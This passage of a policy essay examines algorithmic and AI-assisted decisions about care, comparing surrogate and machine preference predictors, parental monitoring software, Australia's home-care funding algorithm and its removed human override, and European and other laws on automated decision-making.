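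This is a reasonable defence of human discretion, but reviewers can abuse it, since anyone who predicts badly can claim to have had other aims. An institution can test the claim by asking reviewers to record which value led them to depart from the software. If a screener says she gives weight to a family's recent investigations, she should do so for families of every race, and her supervisor can check whether she does. The institution could also show two reviewers the same forecast and compare their decisions. Disagreement would not prove that either was wrong, particularly in a hard choice, but a reviewer who contradicts herself on near-identical files is probably not applying any value.

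Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person whose life the decision affects. A caseworker might have all the time and skill she needs while the family has no chance to understand the decision, question it or change its terms. Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for decisions that transform a person's life and are hard to reverse. The illusion in the title arises when someone picks from ranked options that software presents but had no part in deciding what the options were or what counted as a good result.

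Ji's paper is a philosophical argument and reports no experiment showing that people decide better when institutions follow its advice. The advice also fits some cases better than others. Parents under investigation should be able to correct a false record, but they should not have the final say over whether the county visits, because the child's safety is at stake and the child may be too young to speak. The father, by contrast, is an adult choosing where to live. A social worker could carefully check the software's estimate of his next fall and still leave him out of the decision. Asking him would do little to improve the forecast, but he is the one who knows how much risk he would accept to stay in his own house.

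## Care, treatment and upbringing decided within a family

The father who has fallen twice can still say how much risk he would accept. If a stroke left him unable to speak, his daughter would probably have to decide on his treatment. Her authority would come from their relationship or from his having chosen her, and she would use it without most of the safeguards that helped people correct the American lung score. Families don't publish the weights they use, rarely have to give reasons, and usually have no board to hear an appeal. The person affected may also be unable to challenge the decision, as with an unconscious patient or a four-year-old child.

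A family instead has knowledge of that person, and usually affection for them. Choices about medical treatment are a good test of that knowledge, because researchers can ask people what they would want and then ask their relatives to guess.

### How well relatives guess

When an adult loses the capacity to make decisions, doctors in many countries turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, to decide on the patient's behalf. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, not what she would prefer or thinks best for the patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 article, separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. A machine could help answer the factual question without having any bearing on the moral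 claim.

Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, combined 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, the patient imagined being in a coma after a stroke, with little chance of waking, and said whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stopped. The surrogate separately predicted his answer. Across all the scenarios, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by default, and earlier conversations about treatment made no difference.

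Other evidence mostly supports the figure for surrogates' accuracy, but it is less clear whether earlier discussion improves it. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, found a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. One of the studies it lists, of 50 pairs, associated earlier discussion with a 29% increase in accuracy. In another, surrogates were more accurate after hearing the patient talk about his values with a member of the study team. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older people and their partners, cites research in which discussion seemed only to make surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know. If that is right, discussion makes some families more confident without making them more accurate.

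A year after their review, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler made a more damaging comparison. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), they tested surrogates against a rule they had written, which ignored who the patient was. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if he had at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why both figures are well above 68%.

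However, two methods can be equally accurate on average and still make different mistakes. In one American survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of adults would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that predicted refusal for everybody would be right about those adults and wrong about all the others. A wife who knows that her husband's faith forbids giving up treatment may be right where the rule fails, but misjudge a more ordinary decision. So the figures don't show that a rule could simply replace her.

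### What deciding does to relatives

*Systematic Review: The Effect on Surrogates of Making Treatment Decisions for Others* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) covered 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates, the people who make these decisions. At least a third of them had suffered emotionally from deciding, according to a summary of the review, *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*. That figure is rough because 29 of the 40 studies were qualitative. The surrogates most often described stress, guilt, and doubt about whether they had chosen correctly. HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* reported that these effects could last for months and sometimes years.

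Nine of the studies also found benefits, such as the satisfaction of having helped. The most common source of relief from the burden was knowing which treatment the patient would have wanted. This gives defenders of prediction a second argument besides accuracy, and Danaher hoped machines could sometimes provide this kind of relief. But it is an equally good argument for getting people to write down their wishes, because a relative who has read them no longer has to rely on a prediction.

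### Two kinds of predictor

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with these people and estimate the probability that he would want a particular treatment.

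Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a version built on the patient's own words. Developers would fine-tune a general language model by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of texts, such as the patient's emails, blog posts, medical records and transcribed conversations with doctors. While he was still well, the patient could also answer questionnaires or play a game that made him trade one consideration against another.

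The model would predict which treatments the patient would want, how he would want others to decide for him, and how strong and certain each preference was. Relatives and doctors would read the predictions and still make the decision together. Rid and Wendler's proposal also includes versions in which the software might replace the relative in key parts of the process.

Earp and colleagues describe S, a 26-year-old woman with severe brain damage who depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. The population-based predictor might indicate that most women like her would refuse the feeding, while the personalised one, using things S had written, might indicate that she would have wanted it to continue.

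A preference predictor forecasts how S would have weighed survival against the life she now has. Because it forecasts a value judgement, rather than an outcome such as how long a liver patient will live, the forecast is easy to mistake for the decision. Its developers also make value judgements. They can train the model on medical questionnaires more often than on shopping history, which makes the questionnaires count for more. Most people would approve of that, but somebody also has to decide whether an angry email from last year should count for more than a calm one from 2010.

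### Recent tests

Two critics of the personalised version, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, have since helped to build a predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss people from a European survey on ageing. The researchers trained three models to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used what a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and the third had richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy.

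The comparison with partners is convincing because the models and the partners were predicting the wishes of the same people. Comparing 70.6% with the 68% from the 2006 review shows much less, since the questions were different. The study also covered only one treatment and drew its participants from the general population, who may answer differently when the decision is real.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the personalised version in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. In four workshops, 15 people trained an agent based on the language model GPT-4o to decide about CPR for them. The five scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with the family in dispute. Participants and the agent agreed 86.7% of the time. That would be 65 of 75 decisions if everyone completed all five scenarios, so five different answers would have moved the figure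 by nearly seven points. Participants could also tell the agent more about themselves between scenarios, which an unconscious patient can't do.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used a promising method. Given 28 of each patient's answers, GPT-4 had to predict 20 more, on choices that traded survival against health limitations and cost. But the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, so the result can't show how well the model would do with a particular person at the end of life.

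Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that their own version still needs thorough testing. They also concede that nobody can ask the patient whether the prediction was right, and that if he recovers, the illness may have changed what he wants. No test will remove this difficulty. They reply, correctly, that relatives' guesses are just as hard to check. But anyone who delegates to the software will still discover few of its mistakes by watching how it performs on real patients, so oversight has to come mainly from tests on people who can still answer.

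### What a probability can settle

Earp and colleagues argued in 2024 that a predictor need only be somewhat more accurate than relatives to be useful. Critics replied that it should be much more accurate before anyone used it to question relatives or settle their disputes. A rough calculation shows that both sides are partly right.

Suppose a relative is right 68% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a predictor is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in about 57% of cases, and when they agree they will be right about 83% of the time. When they disagree, the predictor will be right only about 52% of the time, which is too close to chance to justify overruling the relative. So a daughter has good reason to worry less if the software confirms her guess, but if it contradicts her, she learns mainly that she should be less sure.

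In S's family, by contrast, if her husband and her parents are equally reliable and disagree, their guesses cancel out, and the predictor's answer is right 70% of the time. That is better than tossing a coin, even though the predictor is hardly more accurate than they are. The figures are optimistic, because people and software probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, if S always sounded more cheerful in writing and conversation than she felt, she would have misled both her family and the predictor.

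Even a reliable probability does not tell the family what to do. Suppose they think that letting S die when she would have wanted to live is k times as bad as keeping her alive when she would have refused. If p is the probability that she would refuse, stopping the feeding is the better choice only when:

p > k / (1 + k)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and any probability above 50% is enough. If k is 3, the family needs more than 75%, and if k is 9, more than 90%. A prediction of 70% would justify stopping in one family and continuing in another. S may have had her own view about which mistake was worse, and a careful predictor would try to estimate that too. But a developer who makes the screen show "would refuse" whenever p passes 50% has set k at 1 for every patient, probably without noticing.

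The probability may also be less reliable for some patients than for others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both mistrust of medicine and cultural differences. It adds that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. The developers of a resuscitation aid, writing for BMJ, found it hard to say whether it should predict the order in the patient's file, the order the patient would have wanted, or the one the patient and doctor would have agreed on after discussion. Software trained on the orders in patients' files would learn to predict what hospitals wrote down, including for patients whom no one had asked.

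### A prediction is not a permission

If your bank correctly predicts that you would approve a payment, it still doesn't have your approval. Some critics of preference predictors similarly argue that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than giving him the treatment he would have picked, because it also matters how others reach the decision and whether they act on his reasons. Starke and Jox argued that understanding a patient's reasons requires a shared history with him, which software lacks.

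Earp and colleagues reply that relatives often don't understand the reasons either, and that a model could at least point to evidence. In their example, a man was saddened by the condition of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke, and wrote in an email that he would never want to live like that. A relative could look up the email and judge whether he meant it. This is a good, if limited, answer, because a real email is useful to the family whether or not the model used it in its prediction.

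The comparison with the bank has a weakness, since an unconscious patient can't approve anything and his daughter's guess is not his approval either. But he may have appointed her to decide for him. If he did so knowing that she sometimes misreads him, her authority comes from him and covers some honest mistakes. A machine doesn't acquire that authority by being more accurate, just as a stranger with better judgement wouldn't. The argument is weaker for a relative who decides only because the law puts her first in line, and it doesn't apply to a patient who has no one. Six of the 15 people in Sim and colleagues' study could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them. For such patients the alternative may be an official who has never met them, which makes a prediction based on their own words look much more attractive.

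It is uncertain how many patients would want a relative to decide for them. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% preferred a surrogate to make decisions for them (95% confidence interval 17% to 90%). One study reported only 2%, and without it the estimate rises to 71% (52% to 91%). Even the higher figure doesn't show that patients would accept a surrogate's wrong guesses if a machine could prevent them.

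*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, and the other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. A common theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. That view is hard to reconcile with substituted judgement, which is meant to make decisions follow the patient's wishes. Some of those interviewed also feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, a danger that a purely philosophical debate about autonomy can leave out.

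The personalised predictor would also forecast how the patient would want the decision made, including how involved he would want his family to be. This could help if he had often said that his sister should stay out of it. But if the software predicts that he would have wanted to leave the decision to software, its own prediction is the only evidence that it should decide, and a hospital shouldn't rely on that.

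It is better to settle the matter before he loses capacity. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people could state in an advance directive, a document that records their wishes for later treatment, whether they wanted a surrogate or a predictor to decide. More recently, Ballantyne and Style proposed that the personalised predictor could draft the directive for the person to correct and approve. He could then correct a wrong prediction in a few minutes, and once he had signed the document, his relatives would have his own instruction. A team at the National University of Singapore is developing a similar tool, which is meant to show the values behind each suggestion and point out where a person's answers conflict.

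Most people never complete a directive, and none covers every situation, so some families will still have to choose. A daughter who reads a prediction, compares it with what she remembers and then decides has delegated only the forecast. The prediction may comfort her, as Earp and colleagues hope, but it could also make her feel worse if she goes against it and her father dies. A hospital that acted on the prediction because the relatives were slow or quarrelsome would be using authority that neither the patient nor the family had given it.

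### Bringing up a child

Very little of this applies to a young child. Software can try to recover the values an adult held before her illness, but a baby has never held any. Teenagers who can make a medical decision are closer to adults, and their wishes should guide their doctors. Between those ages, it isn't clear what a machine would be predicting. What a girl of six will care about at thirty depends partly on how her parents raise her, so they can't decide how to raise her by forecasting it.

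Parents also do more than carry out a child's wishes. In *Family Values* (2014), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift justify parents' authority by the relationship it makes possible. Children need an adult who loves them, knows them well and has the authority to look after their interests, and many adults have a deep interest in being that person for a child. Parents may do what this relationship requires, but they have no general right to give their children every advantage they can. In Brighouse and Swift's best-known example, bedtime stories and elite private schools can both put a child ahead of others, but only the bedtime stories are part of a close family life.

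Their argument suggests a way to sort the decisions parents might hand over to a machine. Some decisions benefit a child only by being good ones, so it hardly matters who or what makes them. With others, the child also benefits from having a parent think about her, explain the answer and listen to her complaints, and better software can't supply that benefit.

Parents can mostly leave a chore rota to a machine. The rota still involves a value conflict, because giving two children equal time on chores may be unfair to the one who finds the work harder. But the family will know within a week whether it works, and a child who thinks it unfair can say so. Parents can also let a device enforce a limit on screen time, provided they choose the limit. A tablet that switches itself off at eight saves a nightly argument, but it will also cut off a call with a grandmother. The parents are still responsible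 for the rule they set, so they have to be willing to make exceptions rather than answer every request with "the tablet decided".

A choice of school can be hard to undo, and the family may not know for years whether it suited the child. Software can compare journeys and exam results, and it can rule out a school that is worse than another in every way the family cares about. How to weigh a demanding curriculum against staying with friends depends on what the child is like and what she says when her parents ask.

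Under Brighouse and Swift's argument, parents have no right to buy an advantage, so a public authority may allocate school places by its own rules. New York City, for example, asks families to rank schools and uses an algorithm to match children to them. Parents exercise their judgement when they rank the schools, and they would give that up by letting a chatbot fill in the form.

The conflict between independence and safety arises again when parents monitor a teenager, who is gaining independence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software scans a boy's messages for signs of serious danger, which appear in 5 weeks out of every 1,000. The software catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks. Over 1,000 weeks it would raise about 54 alarms, of which only four or five would be real. A mother who read his messages after every alarm would invade his privacy about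 50 times without cause. She might accept that if he had recently been in danger and refuse it otherwise, but if the company fixes the alarm's sensitivity, it makes this choice for her and every other family.

The research on patients and their relatives cannot show how children fare when parents rely on software like this. The caregivers who wanted control over a software assistant were looking after older relatives, and their wishes are not evidence of how such an assistant affects a family. The case for keeping these judgements with parents therefore rests on an argument about the relationship, without measured results for children.

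That argument does not rule out monitoring. Outside cases of abuse or neglect, where an agency like Allegheny County's may step in, a teenager can appeal to almost nobody except the parent who installed the software. So she should tell him what it looks for, listen to his objections and agree with him on when she will turn it off. When the software raises an alarm, she should usually talk to him before she reads anything. If she lets it lock his phone and notify his school by itself, she gives up the part of the decision that most needs someone who knows him.

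## Australia's home-care algorithm and the legal limits on automated decisions

An Australian assessor who thinks the government's software has given an older person too little help cannot override the result, because the law ties it to the answers she enters. She has less control than a mother who regrets installing monitoring software on her son's phone and can remove it the same evening. Suppose the father who has fallen twice lives in Australia and wants to stay in his house with paid help. Even if his daughter and the assessor agreed about what he needs, he would still get the level of funding that the software assigned.

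### From the interview to the funding level

The software is called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessor interviews the father and records his physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs in a structured form. The form combines 11 separately validated assessment tools, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* (2026). One algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year. Another assigns a priority category, which affects how long he waits. The assessor then helps prepare the support plan and approves certain services, but only within the limits of the automated result, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*.

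The tool is a fixed-rule system that applies the Aged Care Rules 2025, so a clerk with a calculator could in principle reach the same result.

People still had to decide what the rules should be. The article in the Hindustan Times argues that the best method would have been to assess many older people, record the care they needed and received, and check how well they did with it. It finds no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. Such an estimate is partly a value judgement, because the hours of help the father needs with washing depend on how often he ought to be able to shower and how much risk he may take by showering alone.

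Errors can also build up across the form. If each of the 11 tools were right 95% of the time, a hypothetical figure, and their errors were unrelated, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. Many small errors would leave the funding level unchanged, but one that moves someone by a level changes their funding by roughly A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, which may decide whether the father can stay at home.

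### How assessors lost the override

The government originally planned to let assessors change the tool's result. HelloCare reported that official guidance from May 2025 told assessors they could accept or adjust the result, and that the tool had buttons for doing so. But when the tool became mandatory in November 2025, assessors could no longer adjust the result. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. According to Aged Care Guide, it later emerged at a Senate hearing that officials had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

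Complaints soon reached Parliament, where in February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened were assessed at a lower level of support. The department had by then received 834 requests for internal review.

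Reviewers changed about 59% of the results they ruled on. Aged Care Guide lists 132 decisions that they varied or set aside and 92 that they affirmed. It also lists 215 requests that people withdrew and 102 that had no legal standing. The 59% figure doesn't show how often the tool is wrong overall, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review. Others with an equally bad result may have been too ill or tired to ask, or may not have known that they could.

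A right of appeal also achieves less when the rules leave no room for judgement. In Australian administrative law, someone who reviews a decision on its merits generally has the same powers as the person who made it. If an assessor wrongly recorded that the father can climb stairs, a reviewer can correct the answer and run the rules again. If every answer is right but the result still seems far too low, the reviewer is bound by the same rules as the assessor. People also often don't know how the tool scored them, so they may struggle to say which answer they dispute.

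### Why the government wanted consistency

The health department, which runs the system, has a serious argument for restricting assessors' discretion. Aged-care funding is limited, and the department says that standardisation lets it distribute support consistently and equitably. An assessor meets the father but not the woman who will wait longer if he gets more, so the assessor will tend to find more reasons to raise a level than to lower one. Raising ten people by one level at A$10,000 each would cost A$100,000, which could otherwise pay for nine people at the lowest level. Families who argue well would probably gain most. The American bail studies also suggest that many professionals make predictions worse when they override an algorithm.

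But identical answers can describe people with different needs, and two assessors may record different answers for the same person. Calculating every result the same way solves neither problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, a summary of Guardian reporting. If unqualified people were filling in the form, the results were less consistent than they looked.

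Politicians also dispute how scarce home care is. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* quotes an MP as saying that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. She cited an industry body's claim that providers could have served 30,000 more people. Rae replied that providers had been unable to keep up with demand. If he is right, giving the father extra hours still takes a care worker away from someone else, so the case for rationing holds despite the unspent money. If the industry body is right, the government could have been more generous without making anyone wait longer.

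Consistency is therefore a good reason to control overrides, but a weaker reason to abolish them. Auckland let staff depart from its surgical scores and reviewed whether the departures were appropriate. Australia could have set a budget for overrides and compared how often each assessor used them.

### The Senate's bill and the Ombudsman's report

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a private member's bill to bring the override back. Its main provisions would let assessors vary a result they judged clinically inaccurate, require notices to explain how the tool had been used, and allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to ask for a reassessment (HelloCare, 2026). Ruston, the Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne, the independent David Pocock and others got the bill through the Senate. It had not passed the lower house when iTnews reported on it in July 2026, and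 in late October assessors still had no power to replace a result.

The government offered narrower remedies. In July it announced a procedure that let assessors refer to the department any results they thought wrong. On 16 October it announced a stronger form of review for some decisions, and it expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. These routes give the decision to someone who is further from the older person and may be slow to reply, but they let officials see similar complaints together, which a single assessor could not.

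Letting assessors edit their answers, rather than override the result, would work well for a wrongly ticked box. But if every answer is right and the assessor still thinks the father needs more care, she has a reason to make him sound frailer than he is. Anyone studying the records would then mistake her disagreement with the rules for a fact about his health. Letting her openly override the result is better for him and for the people who maintain the rules.

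In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", which undermines the department's main argument. He also said that the department had failed to grasp important parts of the law behind its own system, and that this might still be true.

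The report includes a complaint from a family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs. The system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months. One complaint can't show how often this happens, and Anderson did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how many people received a wrong one. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted in April that his investigation covered the complaints, not the algorithm itself. His findings are strong evidence of poor administration but only indirect evidence about the rules.

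The department defended its testing by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, EconoTimes reports. Both can be right, since trials may show that a question about walking is clear and reliable without showing that the algorithm gives enough money to people who have trouble walking.

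His ten recommendations included letting the officials who make assessment decisions replace an automated result. The department only "noted" that one and pointed to its escalation process. A Senate committee also went further than the government's remedies. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment. An override at that stage helps people who would never lodge an appeal. HeadTopics also cites more than 6,400 people who died while waiting for funding. That figure shows how serious delay can be, but the tool may have ranked some of those people correctly in a queue that was too long.

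Ministers have promised an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The review could supply the missing clinical evidence by having several experienced clinicians each assess the same older people without seeing the tool's results. If the clinicians mostly agreed with one another but not with the tool's results, the rules would probably need changing. If they disagreed with one another as much as with the tool's results, the government's case for a common rule would be stronger.

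### Robodebt and the missing discretion

Critics compare the home-care tool with Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but Robodebt often took annual income from tax records and averaged it. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging over 26 fortnights gives her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, even when she earned nothing, so she could appear to have been overpaid. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was not valid.

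A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, made 57 recommendations in 2023. According to EconoTimes, Anderson found that the health department had failed to carry out two of them. The first was meant to let people ask for a review of an automated decision, read a plain explanation of it, and look up the rules and algorithms behind it. The second would have set up a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

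Comparing the home-care tool with Robodebt is useful for thinking about transparency but misleading about the law. The home-care tool applies rules that the legislation requires, whereas Robodebt applied a calculation that the legislation did not support. A court could stop a scheme like Robodebt by enforcing existing law, but assessors can't get the power to override the home-care tool unless the law changes.

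In home care, the law itself took away human judgement, whereas in a less famous Australian failure, software bypassed a case-by-case judgement that the law required. In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payment after a breach of the rules, but nobody added that step to the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, the error went undetected until September 2023, and the employment department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. Part of the explanation was that the officials who drafted the law did not know how the system worked.

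### Laws that reserve discretion for officials

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority make a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion here means choosing between several lawful outcomes, and a margin of judgement is room for the authority to decide whether an open term, such as "suitable", applies to a case.

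This rule would have caught the automated cancellation of job seekers' payments. It probably would not have caught the home-care tool, because legislation permits the tool and its rules leave the assessor no discretion once she has entered her answers. A legislature can satisfy the German test by turning an open judgement into a points table. Someone still has to settle the conflict between the father's needs and the budget, but they do it when the table is written, before the assessor arrives.

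German social benefits come under a different provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the person reports and the automated procedure would miss. If the form had no place to record that the father is much more confused at night, an official would have to look at that information once it was reported. But she could award no more than the benefit rules allowed, so the provision protects people better against incomplete facts than against a bad rule.

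Finland adopted general rules on automated decisions in 2023, also as part of its administrative procedure law. An authority may automate a decision if it has judged beforehand that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The decision must follow processing rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes models that learn their rules from data.

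The home-care department could argue that its tool fits the second possibility because an assessor examines each person before the software calculates a level. But the assessor considers only the questions on the form. If she concludes that the level is clinically inappropriate, she has found something that needs individual consideration, yet it has no effect on the software's result. A Finnish court might therefore have had grounds to object where a German one would not. At the least, the authority would have had to justify in advance why it believed the answers captured everything requiring judgement.

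New Zealand's government describes a similar limit in *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), in which the minister Louise Upston says that welfare decisions will be automated where they are "straightforward and do not require discretion". The Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026) claims that the same legislation allows any benefit decision to be automated. If the Greens are right about the legal power, the limit is mainly a promise about how the government will use that power, and a later minister could abandon the promise without asking Parliament. Even a binding limit would have the same gap as Germany's, because Parliament could remove the discretion from a decision and so allow it to be automated.

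### Laws that ask who really decides

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

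In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender decided whether to grant the loan. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could say that it hadn't decided, the lender might be unable to explain the score, and the applicant would have no effective protection.

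Under this reasoning, the assessor's presence in home care would not matter, because she gathers the information but the result follows whether or not she agrees with it. A bank could at least ignore SCHUFA's score. The tool would therefore very probably count as automated decision-making under Article 22, even if the department said that a qualified person had carried out the assessment.

The Australian government could still have relied on the exception for decisions authorised by law. It would then have needed suitable safeguards, and the use of health data would have added stricter conditions. The safeguards would probably have meant a way to reach a person who could examine the case and change the outcome, not just check the arithmetic. The GDPR would not clearly have required the assessor to have that power during her visit. It would have helped the father if he or his daughter had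 asked for a person to review the decision, but it might have done nothing for someone with dementia who lived alone and accepted the letter as final.

Article 22 is also harder to override than section 35a because EU law takes precedence over national statutes. A national parliament that authorised the tool could not simply leave out the safeguards. Section 35a is an ordinary statute, so the German parliament can make exceptions to it by passing another one.

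People need an explanation to use any of these rights. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a person subject to such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might help to explain how a change in the person's data would have led to a different result.

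That differs from what the Australian department did on 6 October, when it published information about its funding algorithm. Anderson was glad of the release, but he could not yet tell whether it gave outside experts enough to recalculate people's results. Experts need to be able to do this to find faults that affect thousands of people. The father instead needs something like a statement that he would have reached the next level if the assessor had recorded help with dressing every day instead of twice a week. With a points table, the department could easily produce such statements, and he could also use them to see which answer to challenge.

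The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 of the GDPR and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For most significant decisions, an organisation no longer needs one of the old exceptions to rely solely on automation. It must instead tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when no person is meaningfully involved in it.

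The change would matter less for home care than for a loan, because the stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, including health data. But those limits also have an exception for decisions authorised by law where there is a substantial public interest, so British law might well have allowed the tool, with the same right to human intervention afterwards. The answer would have depended on what a court thought "meaningful" human involvement required. An assessor who cannot change anything is a weak example of it, even if she spends two hours with the father.

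### A duty to allow overrides, for AI only

The EU's AI Act comes closest to stating the missing power directly. It treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard, override or reverse an output in a particular situation. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for systems in this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

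But the home-care tool probably isn't AI under the Act. The Act's preamble excludes systems that automatically apply rules defined solely by people, and the Australian department insists that its tool is one of these. The father would therefore have a stronger claim to have a result overridden if it came from a learning system that usually gave good results than if it came from a points table that nobody had properly tested. This distinction makes sense for risks such as unpredictable behaviour, but little sense for the risk that an assessor sees a bad result and has no authority to change it.

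Even for an AI system, a duty on developers would not be enough. According to HelloCare, the Australian tool was built with override buttons, but assessors lost permission to use them. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Green's research on human oversight suggests that people with authority may still miss errors. Assessors who have met the older person are better placed to spot them than most reviewers, but nobody has measured how often these assessors are right when they disagree with the tool.

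### Letting computers make evaluative judgements

Australia has meanwhile moved in the other direction for disability support. In May 2026, the government introduced a bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The bill included a power to use computers for "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, its explanatory memorandum defined these to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind.

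The last phrase addresses a legal difficulty. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. A majority of Australia's Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Where a statute requires someone to be "satisfied" of something, a legislature that wants a computer's output to have legal force has to say so. Doing so removes uncertainty, but also a reason for a person to think about the case.

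Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would let a minister automate decisions that ordinarily depend on human judgement, and would make automated NDIS decisions harder to review. The government describes a more modest purpose in *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a Department of Health, Disability and Ageing fact sheet on amendments made in July. The fact sheet refers to "some administrative tasks", and another version gives processing claims and payments as examples.

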